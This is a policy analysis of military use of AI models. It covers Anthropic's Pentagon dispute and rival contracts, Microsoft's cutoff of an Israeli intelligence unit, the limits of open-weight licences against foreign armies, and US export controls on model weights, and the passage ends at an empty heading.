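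On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That record makes a rehearing a realistic possibility, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

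### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it published is less categorical. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

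The clause's effect depends mostly on the last condition. Because Directive 3000.09 leaves the level of human judgement open, the clause forbids little that the Pentagon's own rules allow. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not permit more. If so, this limit matters, because Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

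OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance clause in early March after public criticism. The new wording rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. It would apply to the protest example, which brings it close to Anthropic's second limit. But the word "intentionally" weakens the clause, because an agency that analyses foreign communications in bulk can collect a great deal about Americans without intending to.

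The terms of Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work are public only through press reports, beginning with The Information. The agreement reportedly allows any lawful government purpose but includes language that the models are not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. "Should not" is weaker than "may not" in a contract, and "appropriate" is as flexible here as in the directive. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

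| Developer | General rule | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Who decides whether a use is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Most military uses | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | The contract, with exceptions only if Anthropic agrees |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance | The Pentagon first; OpenAI says it can also block uses or end the contract |
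| Google (as reported) | Any lawful purpose | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight | Same wording | The Pentagon |

In a leaked internal memo described in Lin's ruling, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a rival writing at a bitter moment, before the March amendment, and his criticism is fairer to the weapons clause than to the surveillance clause. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, also says it could notice a breach, and being able to check compliance may make a modest limit more useful than a strict one without that ability.

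### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's position rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If each private supplier could decide which lawful operations its product may be used for, commanders would have to plan around the moral judgments of many companies. Vague contract terms make this worse. "Lethal autonomous warfare" might or might not include a ship's defences shooting down a crewed aircraft without an officer's approval, and the ship's crew should not have to guess how the supplier would interpret the term.

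Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to operations and then "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Armed forces train with a system and build their plans around it, so they cannot switch to another quickly.

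Anthropic bases its position on what it knows, as the supplier, about its own product. A manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes may refuse to sell it for lifting fifteen, even if the customer is a government and the lift is legal. The government can still buy another crane, so the refusal does not override its decision. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing its operations. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

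The crane comparison fits the weapons limit well, because language models give inconsistent answers to the same military question, as the war games showed, and the developer is well placed to know how often. It fits the surveillance limit less well, because a model might be very good at working out who attended a protest. Anthropic's main objection was that the law ought to forbid such surveillance, which is a political judgement on which a company has no special authority. But the Pentagon's appeal to democracy is also weaker here than on the battlefield, because a government that secretly monitors its own voters can damage the process that gives it authority.

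Neither argument justifies everything its supporters did or asked for. The principle that elected governments decide how to fight justifies the Pentagon in rejecting Anthropic's terms and buying from someone else, but not in making an unrelated business that also sells to the military stop using Claude. A supplier's right to refuse a sale does not entitle it to approve individual operations after the sale, and a real-time call for exceptions would have come close to giving it that power.

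### What a contractual red line can achieve

A red line in a contract gives the developer grounds to complain, end the agreement or withhold the next model. It can also delay a government. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, although it had other suppliers ready and wanted to move quickly. A public refusal can also affect what rivals accept. The timing suggests that attention to the Anthropic dispute helped strengthen OpenAI's surveillance clause, though OpenAI might well have strengthened it anyway.

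A developer's red line cannot keep the military from the forbidden use. Anthropic could not check how the Pentagon used Claude, so even a limit the Pentagon accepted depended on its good faith. A rejected limit does not prevent the use if another developer will sell without it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity, but both companies sold their models to the Pentagon. The Pentagon needed only one supplier willing to sell without Anthropic's two limits. If every leading developer had insisted on them, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel supply.

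The appeals court's decision has made it more expensive for developers to refuse Pentagon demands. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment if they refuse. A developer with little military business might accept that risk, but one that also sells to defence contractors could lose those customers too. Anthropic estimated that the original measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

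A limit must come from Congress or the Pentagon's own rules if it is to hold when the Pentagon changes suppliers. Bills in Congress would make some of these limits law. A law banning mass surveillance with purchased data would apply whether the military used Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" would then not permit that surveillance.

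## What happened when Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit?

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that an Israeli military unit was using, after it found evidence supporting press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. The military kept its other Microsoft services and apparently planned to move the data to a competitor. Microsoft could enforce its terms against a foreign military, which Anthropic could not do against the Pentagon, but Microsoft acted only after journalists had reported the surveillance.

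### What the Israeli military bought

Israel's Ministry of Defense buys these services through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing power and AI models. In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and The Guardian, gave the first detailed figures, based on leaked commercial records. Translation made up about half of the military's average monthly AI consumption in the first year of the Gaza war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The military also bought speech-to-text and document analysis tools. Azure's customers included the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets, but the records do not show how each unit used the services.

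A month later, the Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) drew on internal Microsoft data and interviews. It found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, about 350 times the space needed to store every book in the Library of Congress.

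+972 Magazine, citing leaked records, reported a 64-fold increase in AI consumption for the same month. The two investigations used different records and baselines, and neither gave the starting level. The military had begun buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, so some of the growth probably reflects a low starting point. Both sets of figures are good evidence that consumption rose steeply, but they don't measure what the models contributed to any attack.

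### From a phone call to a target

An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems described the process to Mednick and colleagues. The military uses Azure to compile intercepted calls, texts and voice messages, which it transcribes and translates. An officer can then search the text for, say, two people giving each other directions, and cross-check the result with the military's own AI systems to pinpoint a location. Those in-house systems help identify targets, but there is no public evidence that GPT-4 selected any.

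Translation errors can still affect strikes. One intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. A person's profile shows when they called and whom, but checking the original audio takes an extra step. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can produce sentences that nobody spoke. The Microsoft data do not show which OpenAI models the military used, so Whisper's role in these mistakes, if any, is unknown.

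The Israeli military said that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, and that analysts work with senior officers to examine proposed targets independently. It said its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and have often helped to minimise civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial models. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which could be true even if the military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

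### The stored calls

On 6 August 2025 the three news organisations alleged more specifically that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Sources said the unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure.

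By July 2025, the military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its collection to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and that the collection often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

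Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The leaked documents describe daily contact between the unit and Microsoft's engineers, but engineers can know that a customer is storing audio files without headquarters knowing whose voices are on them. The Israeli military first said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication it denied that Microsoft was helping it to store or process data, or had ever done so. This is hard to believe because Microsoft had already confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

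### Microsoft's two reviews

Three months earlier, on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found "no evidence to date" that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

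The August report led Microsoft to open a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not open the ministry's files.

The first review may have failed because of the people it relied on. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, executives later faced the possibility that employees in Israel, some of them Unit 8200 veterans, had concealed information from the review. Microsoft did not address this possibility in its final summary.

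### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, for "a unit within the Israel Ministry of Defense". In its review, Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but news organisations identified it as Unit 8200.

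Smith relied on the principle that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which the company says its standard terms also prohibit. The Acceptable Use Policy on Microsoft's website in August 2026 did not contain the phrase "mass surveillance", but it banned using online services "to violate the rights of others". Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services is more specific and bans unlawful surveillance and the persistent tracking of people through their personal data without valid consent.

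Other Microsoft terms apply more directly to the use of force. The code forbids using AI services in any way that "can inflict harm on individuals", which, taken literally, would rule out most targeting work. The policy restricts uses in which a failure of the service could kill someone. Microsoft did not publicly invoke either term. The rule it did enforce would not have applied if the unit had translated only the calls of 500 known fighters to choose air strikes.

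Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry, which still buys its software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. Microsoft also still helps to protect Israel's networks. The military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to the Associated Press story *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Manila Bulletin, 2025). Microsoft declined to explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them.

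An unnamed Israeli security official told the agency that the cutoff would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the ease of switching providers makes the statement plausible.

Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee campaign No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that it affected only a few services for one unit. Amnesty International welcomed the step and called for a review of all Microsoft's contracts with Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) published a joint letter asking the company to suspend any business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. The critics are right that the cutoff was narrow. Microsoft's policy partly explains this, since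 it limits a suspension to what is "reasonably necessary", but it doesn't explain why the company publicly examined so few of its other contracts.

### What changed in 2026

The cutoff also had consequences inside Microsoft. The general manager of its Israeli subsidiary left in 2026, along with other senior staff, and Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French management, according to IHRB. On 7 May, shortly before news of the general manager's departure, the American digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish its findings.

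Microsoft announced in early June that it had concluded the inquiry, The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but did not disclose the reply. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the data and that Microsoft did not mention the departures.

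Microsoft promised better checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of existing work, clearer guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. It is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States. None of these measures gives outsiders access to the evidence. The clearance review could lead to the most useful change, because an engineer with a foreign clearance may know what a military customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

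On 7 December 2026, two groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. They cited whistleblower records indicating that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle some of the app's security and authentication functions. On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining Israeli contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). These are allegations, but the Dutch regulator can demand records that journalists could get only through leaks.

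### What a supplier can find out

Microsoft could see that the ministry was using a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but it could not tell what was in the files without opening them. Ten petabytes could be phone calls, drone video or payroll backups. Smith said the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation, and thanked The Guardian because its sources "had information we could not access".

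There is a good reason for that restraint, since a provider willing to read a defence ministry's files might also read a hospital's, and few governments would store secrets with it. But it means that a supplier is better at confirming a specific allegation than at discovering misuse. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after The Guardian's report and more than three years after its engineers began building the system with Unit 8200.

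Suppliers could notice more without reading customers' content. When an intelligence unit suddenly buys vast storage together with speech-to-text and Arabic translation, the combination suggests more than routine record-keeping. Microsoft also reserves the right to run automated classifiers, programs that sort content by type, to detect violations on its AI services, but Smith did not mention any among the sources for the review. Automated checks would be harder on systems cut off from the internet, which accounted for about a third of the military's purchases in the leaked records.

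A provider may also be unwilling to investigate a customer. Microsoft had estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to +972 Magazine. A company expecting that much revenue has little reason to ask why a customer needs to store so much audio. The pressure to ask came from reporters, employees, investors and the risk of legal action in Europe, where the data were stored. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting such services.

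A norm that relies on suppliers to monitor foreign military customers would therefore miss most misuse unless someone else provided information. A more realistic norm would require suppliers to ask which unit will use a service and for what, investigate credible complaints by a deadline, and keep their records for a regulator. Protecting employees who report misuse would also help, since some of the people closest to Unit 8200's project could apparently guess its purpose.

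### A customer that can leave

Even good detection would not have kept the calls off commercial servers. Microsoft cited public reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud. Amazon and Google already sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli military, so the military did not have to build a replacement. Microsoft normally gives customers notice before suspending service, which is fair to them but also gives them time to copy their files. A rule against mass surveillance would need to apply to all the large providers, and a provider that drops a customer for breaking the rule would have to be free to warn the others.

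A cloud supplier can nevertheless measure use, screen requests, close an account and refuse the customer access to its next model. The publisher of downloadable weights can do none of this for a copy that an army has saved on its own computers. OpenAI, for example, released Whisper's weights in 2022, so an intelligence unit can use it to transcribe calls indefinitely without an account at OpenAI or Microsoft.

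A supplier gains more leverage from storing a military's data than from providing a model, because a military that downloads a model still needs somewhere to keep millions of recordings. Unit 8200 approached Microsoft partly because its own servers could not hold all of its recordings. But one source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that buying servers and processors would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft, so a state with enough money and time could replace the supplier's storage too.

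## Can licences keep open-weight models out of foreign armies?

A licence cannot stop a foreign army from using an open-weight model if the army is willing to ignore the terms. To enforce them, the developer would have to know who was using the model, prove a breach, find a court with jurisdiction over that army and win an effective order. In the best-known case, researchers with ties to the Chinese military adapted Meta's Llama despite a ban on military use, and Meta did little more than object. Several newer models have no such ban.

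### What enforcement requires

Copying software normally requires the owner's consent, and an open licence gives that consent in advance to anyone who keeps to its terms. Nothing in the downloaded file enforces those terms, so the weights work just as well for a user who breaks them. To enforce the terms, the owner has to sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. The copyright claim is uncertain because lawyers disagree over whether copyright covers weights, which are numbers produced by a training run.

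To enforce a licence, a model's owner must first know who is using the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offers the weights of its Kimi K3 model free to "any person". A sign-up form would help only a little, since a student could fill it in, download the weights and give them to an army.

Evidence of a breach is just as hard to get. Armies run sensitive software on networks cut off from the internet, and an intelligence summary has no reliable mark showing which model produced it. Unlike a cloud supplier such as Microsoft, a publisher of weights may learn of military use only if the users describe it in public.

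The licensor would also need a court that could hear the case. Courts generally treat foreign states as immune from lawsuits over sovereign acts, and running an army is a standard example. A Chinese court would have authority over Chinese military institutes, but it seems very unlikely to order them to obey an American company's terms.

Even if Meta sued an army for breaching Llama's licence and won, the ruling might change nothing. Meta gave Llama away, so it would struggle to prove a financial loss. A judge could order the army to delete the model, but nobody could check that every copy was gone.

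### ChatBIT

Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on 1 November that six Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. The six came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers' June 2024 paper described a system for processing intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions, but did not specify whether it had entered service.

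The underlying model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2 but give a release date of February 2023, when Meta published the original Llama. Cheung (2024), *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports a training corpus of one trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which also fits the original better. Either version was small and ageing by the time the paper appeared.

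The researchers adapted the model with 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most models' training data. This is a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT was very capable, although fine-tuning a model that has already learned the language takes much less data than training one from scratch.

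Cheung describes low-rank adaptation, an efficient form of fine-tuning that Chinese military researchers have used on Llama. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices to adjust their effect. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers, but two matrices of 5,000 by 8 can adjust it with only 80,000, about 0.3 per cent as many.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* gives ChatBIT about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance in its headline. According to Cheung, that figure belongs to Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, which ChatBIT outperformed. The researchers tested the models with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, so an answer can score well even if it gets the one important name wrong. In the researchers' example, ChatBIT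 described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately and Vicuna did not. The results are good evidence that military researchers could adapt Llama, but only weak evidence that the adapted model would have helped a commander.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the PLA "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also argued that one outdated version of Llama hardly mattered given how much China was spending on AI. Both statements may be right, but neither gave Meta a way to stop the use. Meta had an unusually strong factual case, with named researchers and a published description of their work, but no lawsuit is publicly known.

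Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC also used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and in one simulation the strategies' reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers linked to the arms maker NORINCO explored using the model to control simulated troops. Cheung considers Meta's restrictions ineffective and calls them "paper tigers".

### Meta's exception for its own side

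Three days after the ChatBIT report, Meta let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama for military purposes. Deccan Herald described this as an exception to the ban and named Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril among the contractors. Meta made the same offer in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors*.

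Preparations for the decision had probably begun earlier, although the timing makes it look like a response to ChatBIT. On the same day, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that its engineers had already built Llama into a tool for processing large amounts of data on its own premises.

Meta's ban on military use had therefore mattered more to American contractors than to Chinese military researchers. Lockheed has lawyers, American assets and a reputation to protect, so it had good reason to get permission. The exception also narrowed Meta's objection from military use in general to military use by countries it had not approved.

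### Chinese forces and Chinese models

Since 2025 the Chinese military has had less need for Llama, because Chinese developers now publish strong models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day, but they name the model, which evidence about any army rarely does. Private companies won most of the contracts.

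In October 2025, Reuters separately reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that mentioned DeepSeek that year, according to Taiwan News. The projects in the review included packs of robot dogs and drone swarms that track targets autonomously. The Decoder reports that the review also found military work with Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products, and a patent does not prove that a weapon works.

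Military researchers in China also disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. According to Cheung and Lau, papers from the National University of Defense Technology recommend it for electronic warfare and for equipment with little computing power. Experts at an army artillery academy warned that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones and that a smaller version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other authors worried about data leaks and about losing human oversight of lethal decisions. A senior aircraft designer said his team was already using DeepSeek for research. His statement is stronger evidence of use than a tender, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has been used in combat.

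The PLA was seeking AI for command, intelligence and targeting before DeepSeek's success. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, and open-weight models give its suppliers a free component to start from.

### What the licences allow

Licences differ widely, and several of the most important do not mention armed forces. DeepSeek's licence for its earlier models banned "military use in any way". In January 2025 the company released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that does not restrict what the model is used for. Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, also from 2025, use Apache 2.0, another standard licence with no military ban.

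| Model | Military use | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3 | Banned, with exceptions for approved governments and contractors | Separate licence for services with more than 700 million users |
| DeepSeek's earlier models | Banned | Other prohibited uses |
| DeepSeek R1 | Not mentioned | Keep the copyright notice |
| Qwen3 | Not mentioned | Keep the notices |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Not mentioned | Keep the notices and obey the law |
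| Kimi K2 | Not mentioned | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Not mentioned | Obey the law; large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |

The Kimi licences have become stricter, but only to protect revenue. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covered Kimi K2, let anyone use the model "without restriction". Its main addition to the standard text was a rule that large products must display the model's name. Willison (2026) notes that the K3 licence added the requirement for large hosting businesses. The K3 licence exempts internal use from both commercial rules, so a military headquarters that used the model only internally would not have to display its name. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, requires written permission for commercial use of its M2.7 model, according to BestHub.

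The K3 licence also requires users to obey "applicable laws and regulations". An army that used the model to plan a war crime might therefore breach the licence, but this condition does not restrict using the model for a lawful air strike.

Bans on military use are uncommon partly because of what "open source" means. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term's best-known definition, does not accept licences that restrict what people may use software for, so a developer that wants to meet that definition cannot ban military use. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's restrictions put it outside the group's definition of open-source AI, although Meta's announcement of its military exception used the phrase 13 times.

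### Three months behind

Open-weight models would matter less if they were far weaker than closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer or an approved host. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026. He took an open model's score on a combined index and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high.

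Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that developers may have had stronger private models earlier.

Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

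Even on the larger figures, an army has a capable alternative to closed models. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused to serve a foreign army, it could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's measure is stronger than any closed model on public sale when the Iran war began in February. A limit that applies only to closed models sets the army back by some months and denies it the developer's updates and support. That delay could matter for finding unknown software flaws, where a small lead can be valuable, but it matters much less for translating intercepted calls, which older models already do.

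Benchmarks do not measure how well a model handles military slang or a bad radio line, so the gap in a particular military task could be wider or narrower. Hardware is a more definite obstacle. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and an Nvidia A100 chip holds at most 80 gigabytes, so an army would need about 20 chips just to load the model. A large state could afford that many, but a small drone could not carry them. For work that is not secret, an army could rent access instead, since seven companies were offering K3 by the day Willison described its release.

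### What a military ban can still do

A licence ban can deter companies with something to lose. Suppose a European drone maker with American customers builds Llama into control software for an army that Meta has not approved. Meta could find the company, a former employee could supply documents, and an American court could act against the company's US sales. The company's lawyers would probably advise against the project long before any lawsuit.

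Chinese military suppliers are harder to restrain with a licence, although many are private. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA draws on civilian AI. A supplier with large foreign sales might respect an American licence, but Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, relies heavily on defence orders at home. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that the PLA barred this 266-person company from its procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents. The PLA could punish the company by withholding contracts, but a publisher of open weights cannot withhold its next model from one company without withholding it from everyone.

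Supporters can also argue that a ban expresses a norm even when nobody enforces it. Through its original terms, Meta told engineers and investors that it considered military use unacceptable. But Meta weakened that message by making exceptions for the US government and its allies, and DeepSeek weakened it by dropping its ban. A shared ban among the leading open-weight developers would send a clearer signal, but none exists.

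A published breach could also help a government justify sanctions, because the developer can confirm that it never gave permission. Sanctions can cut a supplier off from banks, customers and chips, which a licence cannot do, but they don't delete a model that has already been downloaded. NORINCO was already under American sanctions when researchers linked to it worked with Llama 2. When the licence allows military use, as DeepSeek R1's does, there is no breach to cite, and governments would have to rely on export law, which does not depend on the developer's terms.

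### A limit that travels with the weights

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the exercises used in later training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. Unlike a licence, this limit works without identifying users, gathering evidence or going to court, because every downloaded copy is equally weak at cyberattacks.

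The cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts, so its failure rate doubled. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, so attackers still received a much better tool. DeepSeek's rival V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, and an army could choose that model instead.

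Later training can also remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and a state has more money and expertise for this than most users. Moonshot's cuts to its model's abilities affect defenders too, although it kept the model's general coding ability. The company argues that open-weight models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention.

Developers can feasibly limit a model's hacking ability by cutting training data, because much of the relevant material is specialised. But most military work with language models consists of translating, summarising and comparing options, and a developer could not remove those abilities without ruining the model for civilian users.

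## Can model weights be controlled like military goods?

A government can require a licence before a developer sends model weights abroad, as it does for missile parts. But anyone who holds the weights can copy them, their military value is hard to measure, and a licence requirement does not stop theft. The United States issued such a rule in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. It still controls the chips used to train and run the models.

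### How export control works

A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses, so governments try to require licences only for risky sales. For example, a machine tool might shape turbine blades for an airliner or parts for a missile. Officials put that type of tool on a control list with a technical threshold, such as cutting accuracy, so that ordinary workshop tools can still be exported without a licence. A company that wants to export a tool above the threshold applies for a licence, and officials consider the destination, the buyer and the stated use.

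They may also demand checks on the end user, because a respectable importer can resell to an arms factory. For example, a January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment. The applicant must also list remote users who are in, or have a parent company based in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

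An inspector can visit a factory to check that a machine tool is still there, but finding model weights on the right server does not rule out a copy elsewhere.

### The January 2025 rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied this method to weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It created a new entry on its control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Exporting them to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in 18 allied or friendly places such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bureau's reasons included advanced military uses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and help for amateurs trying to build weapons of mass destruction.

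The rule exempted open-weight models, in line with the bureau's general practice. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a company in Poland, a NATO member that was not among the 18, but could have published the weights of an equally capable model for any army to download. The rule also added no restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. The bureau wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting foreign customers keep using the models.

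### Which training run crosses the line

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 33.3 trillion tokens.

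According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the count included later training such as fine-tuning. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate includes only those parameters.

| Invented model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 billion | 30 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Original with more general training | 500 billion | 34 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
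| Original fine-tuned on military documents | 500 billion | 30.001 trillion | 9.0003 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Larger model that uses a twentieth of its trillion parameters at a time | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

The third row is the most awkward for a military norm. A billion tokens of targeting manuals and intercepted calls might make the model far more useful to an army but would add only about 0.003 per cent to the computing count. Four trillion more tokens of novels and web pages would take the model over the threshold for control. The threshold was easy to calculate and may have been a fair guide to general ability in 2025, but developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing.

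### From weights back to chips

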